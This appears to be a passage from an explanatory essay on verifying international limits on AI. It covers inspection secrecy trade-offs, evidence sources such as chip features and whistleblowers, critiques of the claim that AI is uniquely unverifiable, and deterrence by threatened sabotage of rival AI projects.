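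Iraq faced this danger after the 1991 Gulf War, when UN inspectors searched the country for banned weapons. In January 1999, a few weeks after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, American officials said that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Many of the inspectors did honest work, but an Iraqi official could reasonably think that inspections helped his enemies choose targets.

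The secrets an AI inspector could learn depend on the site. A tour of a data centre would reveal where its power and cooling equipment is, which would help anyone who wants to bomb it. Access to the machines might let an inspector steal a model worth billions of dollars. A drone's targeting software may be more sensitive still, because an enemy who learns how it recognises a tank can design camouflage to fool it.

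The two-state game from earlier shows when the loss of secrets prevents an agreement. Mutual restraint was worth 3 a year to each state and mutual racing was worth 1, so each gained 2 from an agreement. Suppose the least intrusive inspections that would deter cheating made each state lose secrets worth 1 a year. Both would still be better off with the agreement. If they lost secrets worth 3, each would rather race, even though both know that inspectors would catch a cheat.

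Verification methods could expose less sensitive information by revealing only the answer to the inspector's question. An inspector doesn't need to see a model's weights to know whether its training run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Baker and colleagues want confidential checks for this reason. Such checks are harder to design for weapons, because the part of the software that the agreement restricts is often the sensitive part.

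Civilian uses also make limits on AI harder to verify. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that states seeking to limit a military technology don't want to give up its valuable civilian uses. Inspecting a data centre that serves both banks and an army would expose the banks' secrets as well as the army's.

Even so, rivals have sometimes accepted close inspection. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty about a country's domestic politics, such as after a change of leader, can make an agreement possible, according to a summary by the New Books Network, a podcast publisher. An article on the strategy website War on the Rocks adds that states have agreed on arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones. Bad relations between Washington and Beijing are therefore a reason to expect difficulty, but they don't rule out an agreement.

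### Whether AI is the hardest case for arms control

Some pessimists believe AI is harder to control than any weapon states have controlled before. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary paper written with the help of AI, compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and ranks it the hardest to control on all of them. In Dasdan's view, AI has extreme strategic value, has inseparable civilian and military uses, is unverifiable, brings prestige where other weapons bring shame, has low entry costs, has no substitute, leaves states only years to react, and combines military with economic incentives.

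The comparison is partly convincing because AI has more civilian uses than nerve gas or enriched uranium, and governments have strong economic reasons to want it. But the comparison includes that point at least twice, once as strategic value and again as the combination of military and economic incentives.

The older cases were also less favourable to verification than Dasdan suggests. He treats biological weapons as verifiable because they need observable facilities, but the 1972 treaty banning them has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it.

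His claim about low entry barriers is weakest for the most advanced models. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting states coordinate controls, lists goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses, and each has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield estimates that the largest training run of 2030 could need as much power as a city of a million people. An entrant using that much power would be much easier to notice than a start-up.

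Belfield proposes an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, that would certify national AI rules and audit data centres. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. This would give countries that depend on imports a strong incentive to get their rules certified, but a weaker one to China, which restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 in 2026 to promote its own chips. Though optimistic, Belfield expects that building such institutions could take decades.

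The most direct answer to Dasdan's claim that AI is unverifiable comes from Baker and colleagues. After reviewing earlier research and interviewing 18 experts, they identified six largely separate sources of evidence:

- security features built into chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
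- ordinary spying

They conclude that states could eventually become confident that nobody was breaking rules on large-scale AI. Having several sources of evidence helps because a cheat must defeat all of them. In a hypothetical case where each of three independent sources had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. But real sources might fail together, for example if a government hid a site from satellites and also staffed it only with fierce loyalists.

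The human sources are the only ones that need no new technology. A large secret project employs many people, and Scher suggests financial rewards for informants and asylum for their families. He cites an American financial-crime programme that gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Nobody knows how many Chinese or American engineers would inform on a secret military project when informing might mean life in prison.

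Baker and colleagues also chose a favourable case, since their conclusion covers projects that use thousands of chips for months. They accept that the technical methods can probably be circumvented until research advances. Dasdan's stated subject is AI at or above human level, which would probably need computing on that scale, but he supports his argument with the spread of drones in Ukraine. That spread is evidence that armies at war quickly adopt a useful weapon, but not that inspectors would miss a data centre with 100,000 chips.

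The pessimists have a stronger case about research. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had needed fewer than eight H100s to develop. No known technique could find every group of eight chips in the world. Better methods also reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Lamberth and Scharre report that the computing needed for one level of image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If large models improved at that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today would take a sixteenth as much in three years, and 10,000 hidden chips could reach it in 18 days.

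An agreement could respond by lowering its limit every year, but each reduction would force inspectors to search for smaller sites. The agreement could also restrict research, as Scher wants. He lists 28 possible ways to check such a restriction, from interviews to automated reviews of companies' code, but says some aren't ready and others may prove undesirable. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough to monitor. That number will matter much less if AI systems take over most of the research.

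The 2025 claim is therefore too broad. Large training runs are probably easier to verify than biological weapons programmes were, if governments build the missing tools and admit inspectors. A drone's autonomy and small-scale research are among the hardest things arms control has ever tried to check, and neither a chip register nor a satellite would help much.

Detection also has to lead to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that Washington tends not to confront violators because it wants to preserve the agreement, and keeps observing the terms long after its opponents have stopped. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk offers some support for this. American satellites found it in 1983, and although it broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, the United States complained for years without leaving the treaty. But in 1989 the Soviet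 government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Patience can work if the violation isn't urgent, but it would work less well for a training run that ends after three months and leaves behind a finished model.

### Threats of sabotage where no agreement exists

If governments can't agree on inspections, they might still restrain one another through threats. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers don't attack each other because either could destroy the other in return.

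Suppose state B starts a project to build AI that would let it dominate every other state. State A fears that the project will succeed or that B will lose control of the system, so A threatens to sabotage it. A might begin with a cyber operation that spoils the training run and, if that fails, bomb the data centre. If B expects this response, it has little reason to start the project. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading AI powers already deter each other in this way because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

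A can make the threat without B's consent, but it needs the same ability to detect B's activity as it would under a treaty, and probably more. Under an agreement, an undeclared data centre is a violation whatever its purpose. Without an agreement, A has to find the site and also judge whether B is using it to seek dominance or to run a shopping service. Satellite images can't show that. Hendrycks and colleagues list surveillance of rival projects among the remaining hard problems and recommend transparency into data centres. Such transparency would require at least some of the cooperation that is missing when governments can't agree on inspections.

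Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is especially severe here, because information that reassures A about B's project also tells A where to strike. B might respond by putting its chips underground or spreading them among many sites. Either would weaken A's threat and make B look as if it were hiding something. Mistakes would also do far more harm than under a treaty, where a false alarm wastes a week on an unnecessary inspection. If A attacked a data centre it wrongly suspected, it could start a war.

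Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular actions, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Neither precaution helps A decide when to act. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a cyber attack that ruins a day's work may delay B by only a day or two. If A waits until it is certain, B may already have finished the model and copied its weights to another site.
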